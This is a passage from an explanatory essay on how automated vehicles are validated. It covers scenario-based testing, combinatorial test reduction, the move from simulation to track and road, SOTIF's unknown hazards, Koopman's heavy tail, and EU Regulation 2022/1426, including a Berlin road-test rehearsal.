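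Eckstein's more recent work shows how much these modelling choices matter. In *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing* (April 2025), Glasmacher, Sonntag and Eckstein reported 435,456 simulated tests of a single situation, in which a car crosses an intersection while another approaches from the right. They programmed the approaching car to keep a constant speed, to adjust its speed to cause a collision up to a certain point, or to keep trying to cause one until the end. They tested eight systems with different combinations of emergency braking, gentler assistance and approach speed.

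The crash rates differed greatly. When the tested car did not react, the other car caused more crashes if it stopped adjusting early than if it kept adjusting. For the systems that did react, the opposite was generally true. Glasmacher and colleagues conclude that engineers should not compare two sets of results without knowing how each test modelled the other road users. This weakens the hope of 2017 that a shared database alone would let companies judge their systems by common criteria, because they would also have to agree on how the simulated traffic behaves.

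The group has continued to work on how to generate and choose tests. ika's *Vorträge und Artikel* lists a September 2025 report that Eckstein co-wrote for the European project V4SAFETY on generating baseline scenarios for predicting safety. He also chaired VDI Wissensforum's June 2026 conference, *Fahrerassistenzsysteme und Automatisiertes Fahren*, whose programme included a talk he co-wrote on sampling scenarios for driving functions based on AI.

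### Too many combinations

Critics could object that scenario-based testing only avoids an impossible distance by requiring an impossible number of tests. If a cut-in has ten parameters and each can take ten values, there are 10 billion combinations. Riedmaier and colleagues say a scenario typically lasts around ten seconds, so running every combination would take more than 3,000 years of simulated driving. Adding another vehicle with four such parameters would multiply this by 10,000.

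The challenger framework slows the growth in the number of combinations by describing only the challenger in detail. For example, it can reduce a line of cars in the next lane to the position and size of the gap between them. But even a simple cut-in involves the road, the weather and the light, so the number of combinations remains very large.

Engineers can also test only some of the combinations. Most failures probably need only a few conditions to coincide, such as low sun, a white lorry and a short gap. If so, it is enough for every combination of values for any three parameters to appear in at least one test, and a single test can cover many such combinations. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) calls this approach, combinatorial testing, a cornerstone of generating test cases.

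The number of tests needed depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. A 2019 study examined nine motorway scenarios for a Level 3 system, with about 10^31 possible tests. Error reports from other fields suggested that no failure needed more than six conditions, but there were no such data for automated driving. The study therefore assumed three conditions in the best case and ten in the worst. Covering every combination of three conditions would take 6.8 million tests, and every combination of ten would take 670 trillion.

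The study then estimated how much less testing would be needed if parts of the system were tested separately. An automated driving system has to detect objects, classify them, predict their movement, plan a response and carry it out. The position of the sun affects detection and classification but not planning, so engineers can leave it out of the planning tests. They can also reuse detection tests across similar scenarios. Simpler parts should fail from combinations of fewer conditions, so their tests can be less thorough.

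Together, these savings help most when the number of tests is already fairly manageable. They cut that number by a factor of about 130 in the best case and 20 in the worst. At ten seconds each, the roughly 50,000 tests that remain in the best case would take less than six days of simulated driving, while the 31 trillion that remain in the worst case would take almost 10 million years.

The study acknowledges that its parameters and step sizes are "slightly arbitrary" assumptions and that nobody had yet tried the method on a real system. Much of the saving also depends on assuming that simpler parts need less coverage. Above all, engineers would still have to prove that testing the parts can replace testing the whole. A camera system might pass its own tests despite a half-second delay, and a planning system might pass when given perfect information, but a car that combined them could brake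 too late.

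## Combining virtual and real tests, and the problem of unknown situations

Cutting the number of simulated tests helps only if a pass in simulation is evidence of how the vehicle will perform on a real road. Pütz and colleagues do not expect simulation alone to be enough for sign-off. They keep Eckstein and Zlocki's 2013 sequence of test methods, which runs from traffic simulation to field operational tests, and take each scenario only as far along it as necessary.

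### From traffic simulation to the road

Engineers first run every scenario within the system's functional scope in a traffic simulation. This can show that the system will probably cope with most of them, for instance because it reacts faster than a person. If another car cuts in 20 metres ahead, with 2.4 seconds to collision, and the simulated car slows down with room to spare, the engineers can treat that scenario as resolved.

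Suppose, though, that the system was handing control back to the driver when the other car cut in. The outcome then depends on what a real person does in those seconds, which a traffic simulation can't determine. The scenario is next tested in a driving simulator, which Pütz and colleagues consider the best compromise between validity and effort for such questions. If the result depends on the car's physics, such as whether it stays in its lane while braking on a wet bend, the scenario is then run on a test track where robots drive the surrounding vehicles. Most traffic simulation programs can read the database's test specifications directly, but the track robots need a converted version.

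The system goes into a field operational test only when the number of unresolved scenarios is at or close to zero. By then the engineers expect the car to handle everything in the catalogue, so Eckstein's method needs road driving mainly to find situations the catalogue lacks. Recordings from the test go back into the database. Pütz and colleagues set no distance for the test.

One weakness of this sequence is that engineers take only the scenarios they recognise as unresolved to the track. If a simulated camera detects a pedestrian at dusk whom the real camera would miss, the car passes the virtual test and nobody repeats it with the real car. Engineers therefore also need to repeat a sample of the passed scenarios on the track.

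### Checking the simulation against real tests

The basic check is to run the same concrete scenario in the simulation and on a track, then compare when the car brakes, how fast it slows and how close it comes to the other vehicle. For driverless vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers that use simulation to show how well its results correlate with physical tests, and that the tool is valid for the scenario concerned. The second requirement matters because a simulator that reproduces braking on a dry road accurately may still fail to reproduce radar reflections in a tunnel.

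Small errors in a simulation can affect a test's result. When Tenbrock and colleagues rebuilt real cut-ins as simulations, the typical sideways deviation was 0.40 metres. Under the EU regulation, time to collision is measured once the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane. If that vehicle moves sideways at 1 metre per second, an error of 0.40 metres shifts that measurement by 0.4 seconds. A car approaching 20 km/h faster than the other vehicle must avoid the collision if more than 0.71 seconds remain, so the error could decide whether a crash counts as a failure.

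Whole-traffic simulations can be much further off. Riedmaier and colleagues describe a Japanese project in which Kitajima and others simulated hundreds of drivers and pedestrians in an area of 6 by 3 kilometres, over 80,000 kilometres in total. Accidents fell from 859 with manual driving to 156 at the highest level of automation. Even if all 80,000 kilometres belonged to the manual run, the simulated drivers would have had an accident every 93 kilometres. By RAND's figures, real American drivers average about 850,000 kilometres between reported crashes. Many of the simulated accidents may have been bumps that nobody would report, but that would hardly explain a 9,000-fold difference. The simulation may still rank two levels of automation correctly, but its crash rate is no use for deciding whether a car is safe enough.

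### Known and unknown hazards

Even an accurate simulation cannot test a situation that nobody thought to simulate. ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), published in 2022, addresses this problem. SOTIF means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a system's own limits or foreseeable misuse. It covers a camera dazzled by low sun, for example, but not one with a broken cable, which is a fault and falls under functional safety.

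The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. The examples here are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car handles a recorded cut-in. Engineers repeat the test after each change. | Low sun hides a white lorry from the camera. Engineers improve the system or restrict its operational design domain. |
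| **Unknown** | The car meets an odd-shaped trailer that nobody tested, and brakes correctly. | The car fails to recognise the trailer. Somebody has to discover this. |

The aim is to make the groups of known and unknown hazardous scenarios both small enough. Engineers evaluate the known scenarios with targeted tests and the unknown ones with, for example, long drives in varied conditions or randomised simulation.

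To judge what is small enough, a company first sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of deaths per hour. It then sets validation targets, the amounts of evidence needed to argue that the system meets the criterion. The standard's guidance allows targets in kilometres or hours, so mileage still has a role under SOTIF. Eckstein's group places road driving at about the same point in the process but sets no numerical target for it.

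A numerical safety target can still take too long to verify by road testing. The European Commission suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for the market introduction of driverless vehicles. Under the formula for death-free driving, a road test would need 30 million hours to show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this criterion, or 34 years with RAND's fleet of 100 cars. The Commission does not require such a test and lets manufacturers use other measures.

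Companies can shorten the test by counting a more frequent event. For example, if one needless emergency braking in 1,000 leads to a death, the criterion permits one such braking in 10,000 hours. The test would then need 30,000 hours without one, which would take the same fleet less than two weeks. This method works well for needless braking, which engineers know about and can count, but less well for an unknown hazard, because nobody can say how often it would lead to a death.

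Simulation can help with the search. *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, from ASAM, which sets standards for automotive simulation and testing, gives an example based on the predecessor of ISO 21448. The software of a lane-keeping system drives a virtual car at up to 60 km/h while the test program varies features such as road curvature and reorders existing scenarios. A test might fail if the time to collision drops below one second. Engineers compare the system with a human driver and add any important new scenarios to the database. A search like this can find unexpected combinations, but only of things somebody has already modelled, so it can't produce the odd-shaped trailer unless the simulation includes one.

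### The heavy tail

The strongest objection to Eckstein's approach is that a scenario catalogue provides evidence only about the situations it contains, and finding rare situations may itself require driving enormous distances. His group conceded part of this in 2019, writing that a catalogue built from driving data alone would need an extraordinarily large dataset to represent every safety-relevant situation.

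Researchers can also use the formula for death-free driving to estimate how much driving they must record to capture a rare situation. To have a 95% chance of recording at least one example of a situation that occurs once in 100 million kilometres, they need about 300 million kilometres of recordings, which is more than 6,600 times the distance in highD.

Recording is at least much cheaper than testing, since any car can do it. In shadow mode, customers' cars run the automated driving software in the background, where it receives real sensor data but can't steer or brake. If 100,000 such cars each drove 12,000 kilometres a year, they would cover 300 million kilometres in three months. Riedmaier and colleagues point out that shadow mode shares the main drawback of replayed recordings, since other road users respond to the driver and not to what the software would have done. Shadow mode is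 therefore better at finding situations than at showing how the software would have handled them.

The American safety engineer Philip Koopman thinks that surprises on the road may have a heavy tail, meaning that each kind of rare event almost never occurs, but there are so many kinds that together they add up to a large risk.

For example, a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles would meet about 1,000 in a billion miles of testing. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, all equally common, each turns up about ten times and the engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the 1,000 surprises are nearly all different. Fixing every one removes about 1% of the danger, so the car still meets an unfixed surprise every 1.01 million miles.

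This is as much a problem for distance-based testing as for catalogues. Driving the billion miles would measure the car's surprise rate accurately but do little to lower it, and a catalogue assembled from the same miles would contain only 1% of the kinds of surprise. It would help if the car responded sensibly to things it doesn't recognise, for instance by slowing down, but neither method tests this directly unless engineers deliberately include strange objects.

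### Can a catalogue be complete?

Eckstein's group responds with the challenger framework, which derives base scenarios from possible collisions. The resulting list is short, and engineers can check it geometrically without recordings.

This reply works for the types of conflict but much less well for their causes. A white lorry in low sun belongs to the base scenario of a slower vehicle ahead, so in a sense the catalogue already contains it. But the low sun and the white paint are parameters of that scenario, and the car will pass every test of it unless somebody thinks to include them.

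In *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (2024), Eckstein's group proposed a way to argue that a scheme of scenarios is complete enough. They used goal structuring notation, a type of diagram in which safety engineers break a main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. They distinguished completeness, which means that the scheme's categories can describe every relevant situation, from coverage, which is how well the available scenarios fill those categories. They tried the method on the inD recordings.

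The separation is useful because a reviewer can accept the categories and still dispute the coverage. The white lorry is a problem of coverage. The scheme fits the recordings from four intersections, but this doesn't show that it can describe situations that have not yet happened. Somebody also has to decide how much completeness is enough, and the diagram can only show that this decision is needed.

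Riedmaier and colleagues argue that a car's safety across its operational design domain is not guaranteed even if it passes every test scenario, or if a deliberate search finds none that it fails. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that the car meets its requirements in all conditions, could give that guarantee, but in 2020 it did not scale to systems this complex.

The remaining option is to update the database constantly. This can't reveal a hazard before somebody meets it, but it can indicate how much is still missing. By a standard statistical estimate, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past surprises whose kind has appeared only once. After a billion miles, that share would be practically zero if there were 100 kinds of surprise, but about 99% if there were 100,000, in which case the engineers would know that the database was far from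 complete.

### How Europe approves a driverless vehicle

EU Regulation 2022/1426 combines all these kinds of evidence. Its original 2022 text covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves in designated car parks. Manufacturers must meet an overall safety target and show, for each safety-relevant scenario, that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving.

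The regulation includes a minimum set of scenarios, some with exact limits. In a cut-in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than its closing speed divided by twice its braking deceleration, plus a quarter of a second to react and build up full braking. For a car braking at 6 metres per second squared with a closing speed of 30 km/h, the limit is 0.94 seconds, or a gap of about 8 metres. A bus with standing passengers can't brake as hard, so its limit is 1.9 seconds, or about 16 metres. Both would have to avoid a collision in the cut-in at 20 metres.

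Manufacturers must also generate their own scenarios. The Commission says the parameters of critical scenarios should not be limited to values already in databases, which partly answers the objection about recorded data.

To compare the scenarios with the overall target, engineers need to add up their risks. Suppose that a dangerous cut-in occurs once in 1,000 hours, that the car crashes in one of every 1,000 such cut-ins, and that one in 100 of those crashes is fatal. Cut-ins would then cause one death per 100 million hours, a tenth of the Commission's indicative limit. Engineers could support the crash rate at 95% confidence by simulating about 3,000 cut-ins without a crash. At ten seconds each, the simulations would take about eight hours, whereas encountering 3,000 such cut-ins on the road would take about 3 million hours.

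This is scenario-based testing at its best, but it depends on the simulated cut-ins matching real ones in both physics and frequency. The sum also leaves out the risk from unknown scenarios. Riedmaier and colleagues call drawing conclusions about overall safety from single scenarios a key challenge of the approach.

According to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), the authorities check the coverage, suitability and robustness of the manufacturer's evidence and sample it, partly through their own tests, rather than repeating all the work. They must test selected functions on a track and check the vehicle's overall behaviour in real traffic. Simulation may support the safety case but can't replace the prescribed physical tests. After approval, manufacturers have to report how the system performs in service.

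### A test drive in Berlin

Germany approves Level 4 vehicles in two steps, first the vehicle type and then the area where it will operate. In June 2026 the TÜV Association, which represents Germany's technical inspection organisations, tried out a method for the road test in the second step. Edgar, a research car from the Technical University of Munich, drove three times from the transport ministry to the events venue Radialsystem while three inspection teams independently assessed its driving. *Autonomous driving testing methodology trialed under real traffic conditions* (All About Industries, 2026) describes the drives as safe and the method as workable.

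The event was a rehearsal, with no real approval at stake. *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung* (Schneider, 2026), the association's letter to the ministry before the event, described the operating area as fictitious. An earlier rehearsal of the approval process had left out the road test for lack of a vehicle, and this one was meant to include it. The plan allowed a week for mapping the route beforehand. A safety driver stood in for the technical supervision that a Level 4 service needs and Edgar still lacks.

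Three faultless runs would be almost worthless as a distance-based test, because a car that failed on 63% of its journeys would still have a 5% chance of completing all three. The inspectors were instead checking whether a car that had passed its other tests could cope with local traffic lights, signs and traffic management. A short drive can reveal that a car misreads the local traffic lights, but it is very unlikely to reveal a rare hazard.

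### Approval without certainty

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, a legal critique of the EU regulation, Eriksson (2026) argues that regulators never resolve the uncertainty during type approval. Instead, they limit where the vehicles may drive, test overall behaviour rather than inspect each mechanism, and rely on road tests and surveillance after release. In Eriksson's view, testing therefore continues after the vehicle reaches the market, and members of the public become subjects in an experiment.

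The regulation largely supports this description. The authority must find the remaining risk acceptable for entry into service, while the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life. Kalra and Paddock's adaptive regulation is similar, but they saw it as a sensible response to uncertainty that no test could remove.

Eriksson is more convincing about the public's role than about the alternative. A pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car can't opt out of the risk as a passenger can. But a regulator who insisted on resolving the uncertainty first would need evidence about rare events that neither test mileage nor a catalogue can supply. Regulators can still limit how many people a new system exposes to risk at first, and require the manufacturer to report surprises quickly enough for someone to restrict or stop the service. The EU's predefined areas and fixed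 routes help limit exposure, although a large fleet in one busy city could still put many people at risk.
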